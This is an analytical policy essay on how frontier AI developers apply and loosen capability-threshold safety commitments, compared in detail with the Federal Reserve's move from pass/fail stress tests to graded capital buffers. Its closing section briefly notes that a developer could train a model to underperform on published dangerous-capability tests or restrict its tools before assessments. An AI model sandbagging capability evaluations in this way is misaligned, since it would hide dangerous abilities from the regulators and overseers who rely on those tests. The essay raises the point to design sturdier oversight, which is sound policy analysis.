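Google DeepMind has reported that several of its models reached its alert level. In spring 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert level for helping with cyberattacks. The company thought a revised model might reach the full threshold within a few months, so it planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards. In August 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which spends longer reasoning about each problem, had reached the alert level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It released the model to paying subscribers with additional safeguards as a precaution.

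In these cases, the alert level worked as intended. In 2025, Google DeepMind thought the full threshold for cyberattacks might be only months away, but in 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro was again at the alert level. Progress towards the full threshold may have been slower than the company feared, or the company may require so much evidence before declaring it reached that a model can stay at the alert level for a long time. Its published conclusions fit both explanations.

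Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published the model card, which reports safety results, about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a pledge it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google had called the first release experimental, and replied that it was meeting its commitments.

### Ways to stay on the easier side

A developer could avoid a threshold's duties in at least six ways. "Documented" in this table means that the act is on record, not that the company did it to avoid a duty.

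| Method | Status | Closest example | Company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker testing | Alleged, indirectly | Report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team | The team remains |
| Convenient choice of tests | Possible | Developers mostly choose their own tests | No specific accusation to answer |
| Narrow definitions | Possible | Anthropic's two judgments on its research threshold | The assessment is uncertain |
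| Timing | Late publication documented, breach of a pledge alleged | Gemini 2.5 Pro | The release was experimental |
| Rewriting the threshold | Documented | Anthropic's version 3.0 | The old rules had become unrealistic for one company |
| Clauses about rivals | Documented as rules | Anthropic and OpenAI | Falling behind could leave less careful developers in front |

The allegation of weaker testing is about staffing rather than any particular test. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in, and that OpenAI disputes this. Even if the report is right, it doesn't show that OpenAI tested Astra less thoroughly. The company used a public benchmark, a new private one and attacks by experts, which left little room to pick a convenient result.

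Some policies leave developers less room for interpretation than others. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine developers' policies, and noted that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. Outsiders can easily check a fixed score on a named benchmark, and the developer can't reinterpret the result afterwards. But the developer still chooses the benchmark and the score, so it can pick a test that detects dangerous capabilities late.

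Developers can still dispute what a written definition means after they see the results. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks can require a model to break into "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A developer that wanted to avoid the label could argue that two systems aren't many. In its expert assessments, OpenAI tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and concluded that the model qualified, so it didn't take the narrowest reading. Anthropic's case is less clear. Its two judgments of November 2026 on the research threshold could both be true, since one rested on expected future models and the other concerned the newest model, but what the company has to do depends on which one counts.

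The clauses that let developers relax their safeguards because of rivals have broadened over time. Williams and Freund trace Anthropic's back to a footnote in its first policy, which let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. The second version allowed loosening if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 made the exception the default. Anthropic now starts from weaker future safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead, whereas it previously started from strong ones and could lower them if competitors did without.

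OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause, under which OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the industry norm even then. It justified Astra's release by arguing that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, not by invoking this clause.

Bank rules have no equivalent, so a bank can't hold less capital just because a competitor is reckless. If several AI developers have such clauses, one careless release could loosen the rules at all of them. A clause can also tighten the rules, as when Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are more effective, if it can do so at a similar cost.

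### Too costly, or too hard to measure and do alone

On one reading of this record, developers declare a crossing when the consequences are manageable and change the rules when they aren't. Anthropic applied ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, then rewrote the policy before it reached the levels whose safeguards looked extremely expensive. Most of the changes to its future commitments lightened its duties. One of Anthropic's own arguments for version 3.0, Williams and Freund report, was that the old policy discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed, because a declaration could force it to pay for very costly safeguards or to pause.

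The other reading is that developers learned the limits of their tests and of what one company could do. Anthropic's biology results and OpenAI's mistake about its research model support the first part. Cost alone also does not explain some of OpenAI's conduct well. The company declared Astra Critical although this brought delays, and it paused its most capable models again in September. It may have had other reasons. Another failure after the break-in at Hugging Face would have been very damaging, and calling a model Critical also advertises how powerful it is.

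However, difficulty of measurement is a weak explanation for loosening a duty. A developer that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can apply the safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did in 2025. An ambiguous biology test also has no bearing on how well a company protects its model weights from foreign governments. The security change has to rest on the argument that one company can't provide that protection alone. The RAND quotation only partly supports this argument, because RAND called its Level 5 impossible at present, but the standard that Anthropic turned into an industry recommendation also includes Level 4. Anthropic may have good reasons to think Level 4 is too expensive unless competitors adopt it too, but that is a claim about cost rather than feasibility.

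The arguments about acting alone and about cost therefore overlap, since a safeguard is expensive for a developer partly because its competitors don't have to buy it. OpenAI now makes the same point. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers combined with government measures to pace frontier development. OpenAI later proposed requiring every developer to show that its safeguards work before its models pass agreed limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It argued that its own pause had hurt it competitively and that a company holding back alone can lose ground. The first shared check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI left open where the threshold should be and how a developer would pass.

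On present evidence, the companies seem to have loosened their commitments more because of cost in a competitive market than because of poor measurement. This doesn't mean they were insincere, but it does suggest that a voluntary gate is least reliable when its safeguards are most expensive, which is probably also when the danger is greatest.

### Evidence that would settle it

Dated internal documents would help most in deciding between the two readings. Evidence that Anthropic began to redraft its research threshold after tests suggested that a model was close to the old one, or after someone estimated what the next safeguards would cost, would favour the first. The second would be more convincing if the redraft followed months of contradictory test results with no model close to the threshold. A regulator could require developers to keep such records, along with every draft of a threshold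 and the test results available at the time.

Shared rules would also test whether a company loosened its own rules only because it couldn't act alone. If so, it should support strict rules that bind every leading developer by law or agreement. Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026 is some evidence against that explanation in its case, because the bill set such a high bar for blocking a model, although the company agreed to revise it after criticism. OpenAI's proposal will become a similar test when someone has to set a number for the first shared threshold.

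Developers' revisions should also differ depending on whether measurement problems or costs prompted them. If measurement problems did, developers would probably revise mainly the thresholds whose tests are ambiguous, and make some of them stricter. If costs did, they would probably loosen expensive duties even where the tests are clear, and leave cheap ones alone even where the tests are poor. Researchers could test this by comparing successive versions of all the developers' policies, though they would need independent estimates of what each safeguard costs.

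Outside assessors could provide the missing comparison for individual models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. If they also recorded which side of each capability threshold they would put a model on, before seeing the company's own decision, the disagreements would help show whether the company's decisions were biased. Honest uncertainty should produce errors in both directions. If the company kept placing models below thresholds that the assessors thought they had crossed, mainly when the next safeguards were expensive, difficulty of measurement would not be a convincing explanation. METR's finding that Anthropic's July models may already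 have crossed an early-warning threshold is one such disagreement, but it would take many more to establish a pattern.

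## What happened when bank regulators replaced pass/fail tests with graded charges

In 2020 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank and main supervisor of the country's largest banks, stopped passing or failing large banks on its yearly stress test and began using the results to set part of each bank's capital requirement. This softened the consequences of a narrow failure, but it also meant that capital requirements could change whenever the test changed.

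### From an objection to a buffer

In a stress test, the Fed estimates how much capital each bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39% (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Under the old rules, each bank submitted a plan for its dividends and share buybacks. The Fed tested whether the bank's capital ratios would stay above the minimums if it made nine quarters of these payouts during a hypothetical recession. If a ratio fell below its minimum, the Fed could object to the plan and block the payouts. It could also object to the quality of a bank's planning, but in 2019 it gave up that power over most banks.

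The Federal Reserve's *Regulations Q, Y, and YY* (2020), adopted in March of that year, abolished the objection to a bank's numbers. A stress capital buffer (SCB) took its place:

SCB = the larger of 2.5% and (D + V)

D is the fall in the bank's common equity ratio from the start of the scenario to its lowest point. V is four quarters of planned dividends as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. Like the fixed 2.5% buffer it replaced, the SCB is added to the 4.5% minimum, and a bank whose ratio falls below the sum of the two faces limits on its payouts.

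Suppose a bank has $200 billion of risk-weighted assets and a common equity ratio of 10%. It plans to pay out 1.4% of those assets over nine quarters, including 0.5% in four quarters of dividends. Leaving aside other differences between the two tests, the results would be:

| Capital lost in the scenario | Lowest ratio in the old test | Old result | New buffer | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
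| 1.0 points | 7.6% | Pass | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| 2.0 points | 6.6% | Pass | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| 4.0 points | 4.6% | Pass | 4.5% | 9.0% |
| 4.2 points | 4.4% | Fail | 4.7% | 9.2% |

Between the last two rows, the bank goes from passing the old test to failing it, while its requirement under the new rules rises by $400 million. The bank already has enough capital to meet the higher requirement.

The old gate was less abrupt than the table suggests, because a bank that saw a failing preliminary result had one chance to reduce its planned payouts. This bank could have passed by cutting $200 million from its $2.8 billion plan. A gate does less damage when a firm can change its plan just enough to pass.

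The new charge is also flat for banks with small projected losses, because it has a 2.5% floor. According to the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), 12 of the 31 banks with a test-based buffer were at the floor in June 2026. The highest buffer was 11.5%, for a US arm of Deutsche Bank.

### The Fed's reasons and the objections

The Fed wanted to remove duplication between the stress test and the post-crisis capital rules, which it had developed separately and banks had to satisfy together. The change reduced the number of capital requirements from 13 to eight, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Finalizes Stress Capital Buffer Proposal, Completing Overhaul of Stress Test Framework* (2020). The Fed saw no need for a separate yearly objection once the test result fed into a buffer with automatic payout limits. It also wanted each bank's buffer to reflect that bank's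 own risk.

Most commenters who addressed the objection supported ending it. Commenters disagreed more sharply about assumptions that the Fed relaxed at the same time. The new formula left out buybacks and counted only four quarters of dividends, although critics pointed out that some banks had continued both into the early part of the 2008 crisis. The new test also assumed that banks' assets would stay constant during the simulated recession, whereas the old one had assumed that they would grow, which meant banks needed enough capital to keep lending. Some commenters wanted banks to still need permission to pay out more than planned, but the Fed generally dropped that requirement.

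These changes make it hard to isolate the effect of replacing the pass/fail test. Using test results from 2013 to 2019, the Federal Reserve estimated that the whole package would raise required common equity by an average of $11 billion, or 1%. The estimates for individual years ranged from a cut of $59 billion to an increase of $78 billion. Requirements for the largest, most interconnected banks would rise by 7% on average, partly because the new buffer was added to a surcharge that the old test did not include. Requirements for the other banks would fall by 10%.

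The proposal could also have forced a healthy bank to stop all payouts over a small capital shortfall. The payout limits applied to a bank's earnings over the past year minus what it had already paid out. For a bank that had paid out everything it earned, that amount was zero, so it could not have paid out anything if its stress buffer then rose and left it slightly short of capital.

The Fed fixed this by using average quarterly earnings, before subtracting payouts, as the base for banks in that position. A bank that earned $4 billion in a year and paid it all out would have a base of $1 billion. If it were just inside the buffer, it could distribute 60% of that, or $600 million, in the next quarter. The penalty for missing a charge may be abrupt even when the charge itself rises gradually.

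The new graduated rule took effect in May 2020, during the pandemic. In June the Fed added a blunt restriction, suspending share buybacks at large banks and capping their dividends regardless of their individual buffers.

### Requirements that move with the test

A bank that passed comfortably under the old system could do somewhat worse the next year without any change in its capital requirement. The new system raises the requirement for any bank above the floor when its result worsens. The result can change because the bank has taken more risk, but also because the economy has changed or because the Fed has chosen a different hypothetical recession or improved its models.

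A sudden increase in a bank's capital requirement can be expensive. The Federal Reserve's *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement*, a proposal from April 2025, warns that a bank might respond by lending less, selling assets or issuing shares at a poor price. Some banks prefer to hold extra capital in case this happens.

Banks seemed similarly cautious when their buffers fell. *US banks tread carefully after record stress buffer cuts*, an analysis by the trade publication Risk.net, covered 21 banks after new requirements took effect in October 2025. Ten had lower buffers, but they reduced their actual capital ratios only modestly that quarter. They may have expected the requirement to rise again, though one quarter is too short to tell.

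The Fed proposed calculating the buffer from the average results of the last two stress tests. If a bank's projected capital losses were 3.5 points one year and 5.5 the next, the formula would use 4.5. Adding 1.5 points for dividends would give a buffer of 6%, instead of the 7% based on the latest test alone.

Averaging makes a temporary jump smaller but also makes it last longer. Leaving dividends aside, one bad result would have this effect:

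| Year | Projected loss | Buffer from latest test | Buffer from two-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 points | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 5.5 points | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 3.5 points | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 3.5 points | 3.5% | 3.5% |

Averaging would spare the bank an unnecessary swing in its buffer if the higher loss in year 2 came from a quirk of the scenario. But if the bank had really become riskier and the projected loss stayed at 5.5 points, averaging would leave its buffer too small for a year.

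Using results from 2019 to 2024, the Federal Reserve estimated that averaging would reduce the typical yearly change in the buffer by about 17% across all banks and 44% for the largest ones. Averaging three tests would have reduced it by about 40% across all banks, but the Fed decided this would rely too much on outdated information. For example, a bank could still be holding capital against loans it had sold two years earlier.

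Averaging also slows reductions. According to Risk.net's *DFAST averaging reform would hit 75% of tested banks*, 16 of the 22 banks that took the test in both 2025 and 2026 would have had higher measured capital losses under the proposal. Averaging raises the measured loss when results improve. If a bank's projected loss falls from 2.0 points to 1.4, for example, the average is 1.7. The 16 banks would not necessarily all have needed more capital, because some could still have been at the 2.5% floor.

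The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) questions whether the falling losses meant banks were safer. The projected fall in banks' capital ratios shrank from 2.8 points in the 2024 test to 1.6 in 2026, mainly because high interest rates increased their projected income. But high rates also reduce the value of fixed-rate loans and bonds, a loss the test largely misses. For now, averaging partly offsets this underestimate by keeping the older, larger losses in the calculation. If later tests captured the missing risk, averaging would delay the necessary increase in capital.

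### A freeze and a final rule

Banks objected to the test's secrecy as well as its volatility. Industry groups sued the Fed in December 2024. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, shared many of their concerns and criticized the test's "limited transparency" and "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed that the Fed publish its models each year and invite comments on the scenarios and on important model changes.

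In February 2026, the Fed decided to leave existing buffers unchanged until 2027 so it could first correct its models in response to comments. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, voted against this. Barr (2026) argued in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that public consultation on the models was making the tests stagnate and that the freeze left buffers at outdated levels, some of them still from the 2024 test.

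The June 2026 test therefore had no effect on requirements, leaving a charge meant to follow risk unchanged for more than a year. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported the smallest overall fall in capital since the 2020 reform. For many banks, the unchanged buffers were probably stricter than new ones would have been, but any bank that had become riskier avoided an increase.

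The Fed adopted final rules on both averaging and public comment in September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr voting against (Federal Reserve, 2026). Averaging will begin in 2028 so that it uses only models the public has had a chance to comment on. The Fed expects the changes to roughly halve yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report.

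Publishing the test has drawbacks. In 2020 the Fed worried that banks that knew the scenarios in advance would engage in window-dressing, making temporary changes to look safer when measured. One commenter also warned that if the Fed published its models, banks would build similar ones with the same weaknesses. GARP (2026), published by an association of risk managers, quotes a supervisor who promised that examiners would closely monitor changes in banks' portfolios.

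Two critics of the reform would weaken the link between the test and the requirement. American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* reported that Barr favours a non-binding test with higher minimum requirements. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official who worked on both the 2020 rule and the 2025 averaging proposal, told 鲍 that the Fed should use the test flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, and stop using it to set capital. The Fed could then change the scenario without changing any bank's requirement, but a bank would have less immediate reason to respond to a bad result unless supervisors insisted.

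### Half-point steps for the largest banks

Eight American banks must also hold extra capital, called a surcharge, because their failure could damage the whole financial system. The Fed scores them on characteristics such as size, complexity and links to other institutions, and the surcharge rises with the score in steps of half a percentage point. In 2026 it ranged from 1% of risk-weighted assets for State Street to 4.5% for JPMorgan Chase.

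For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, each step up adds $5 billion to the capital requirement. If equity costs the bank five cents a year more per dollar than debt, staying on the lower step saves $250 million a year. Regulators base much of the score on year-end data, so a bank near a boundary can gain a lot by shrinking briefly in December.

Banks seem to respond to this incentive. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn et al., 2019) found that systemically important banks cut back a range of activities at the end of the year, which lowered their surcharges. The effect was stronger for banks that had more to gain and for those that could adjust their balance sheets more easily. Unlike a bank that understates its probabilities of default, these banks actually reduced the activity that regulators measured. But the reduction was temporary, so it did little to make them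 safer during the rest of the year.

During the consultation on the 2020 rule, a commenter asked for finer steps to avoid cliff effects, but the Fed didn't change the surcharge. In 2023 it proposed steps of a tenth of a percentage point and averaging more of the data over the year. It didn't finalise that proposal and issued a new one on the surcharge in March 2026. The Fed's voting record listed no final version by late November.

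With steps of a tenth of a point, crossing a boundary would raise the capital requirement of the bank in the example by $1 billion instead of $5 billion, but there would be five times as many boundaries. As with understated risk, smaller steps would probably spread the trimming across more banks without reducing the total. Averaging over the year is a more direct remedy, because a bank would have to stay smaller for months to get the same benefit.

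### Setting AI safeguards from a test score

The Fed runs the stress test that sets the buffer, using its own models and the same scenario for every bank. Banks supply the data, and many also run their own tests, but those results don't determine their buffers. One commenter suggested using the banks' own models, subject to review, and the Fed declined. The 2020 reform therefore provides some evidence about replacing a pass/fail verdict with a charge, but none about whether firms assess themselves more honestly under a charge. The studies of internal models are better evidence on that question.

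An AI regulator could copy this part of the arrangement by running the capability tests itself or appointing someone independent to do so. Developers could then no longer lower a score by testing less thoroughly. They would still have reasons to dispute the regulator's methods, as banks did in court. A graduated obligation would give every developer above the floor a stake in those disputes, not only those near a threshold.

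AI tests also change quickly, because models learn to solve the old ones. If safeguards depended on the score, switching to a harder or easier test could change a developer's obligations even though its model was the same. The regulator could correct for this by running both tests on the same models and adjusting the scale before the new test took effect.

Averaging is useful for AI only if the results come from the same model. Combining several runs of one test would then reduce random error without adding a delay. Averaging a new model's score with its predecessor's could be dangerous. If the old model scored 20 and the new one scores 60, safeguards designed for a score of 40 would be too weak for the model in use. A regulator that wanted more stable obligations could apply increases immediately and average only the decreases. Safeguards would then stay stricter than necessary for a while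 after a real drop in risk, but erring in that direction is safer than making them too weak.

Publishing a test is riskier in AI than in banking. A bank that knows the scenario still has to change its loans or trading positions to improve its result, whereas a developer could train a model to do badly on the published questions while leaving the dangerous ability intact. An AI regulator could publish its methods for comment but keep the test questions secret. Surprise tests would make it harder for a developer to restrict a model's tools just before an assessment and restore them afterwards.

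The bank stress test gives little guidance on how much protection each AI test score should require. The Fed can convert another 0.2 points of projected loss into $400 million of capital because both are amounts of money. No similar conversion exists between a score on a hacking test and the strength of a misuse filter. An AI regulator would have to use evidence about which safeguards work to decide how much protection to require at each score.

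It would also need a rule for what happens while the test is being revised. The Fed could freeze its buffers for more than a year partly because a bank's business usually changes slowly. AI models change much faster, so a freeze could leave the latest model with safeguards chosen for a much weaker one. A safer default would be to keep existing safeguards as a minimum and require stronger ones for any new model that the old test can no longer measure.
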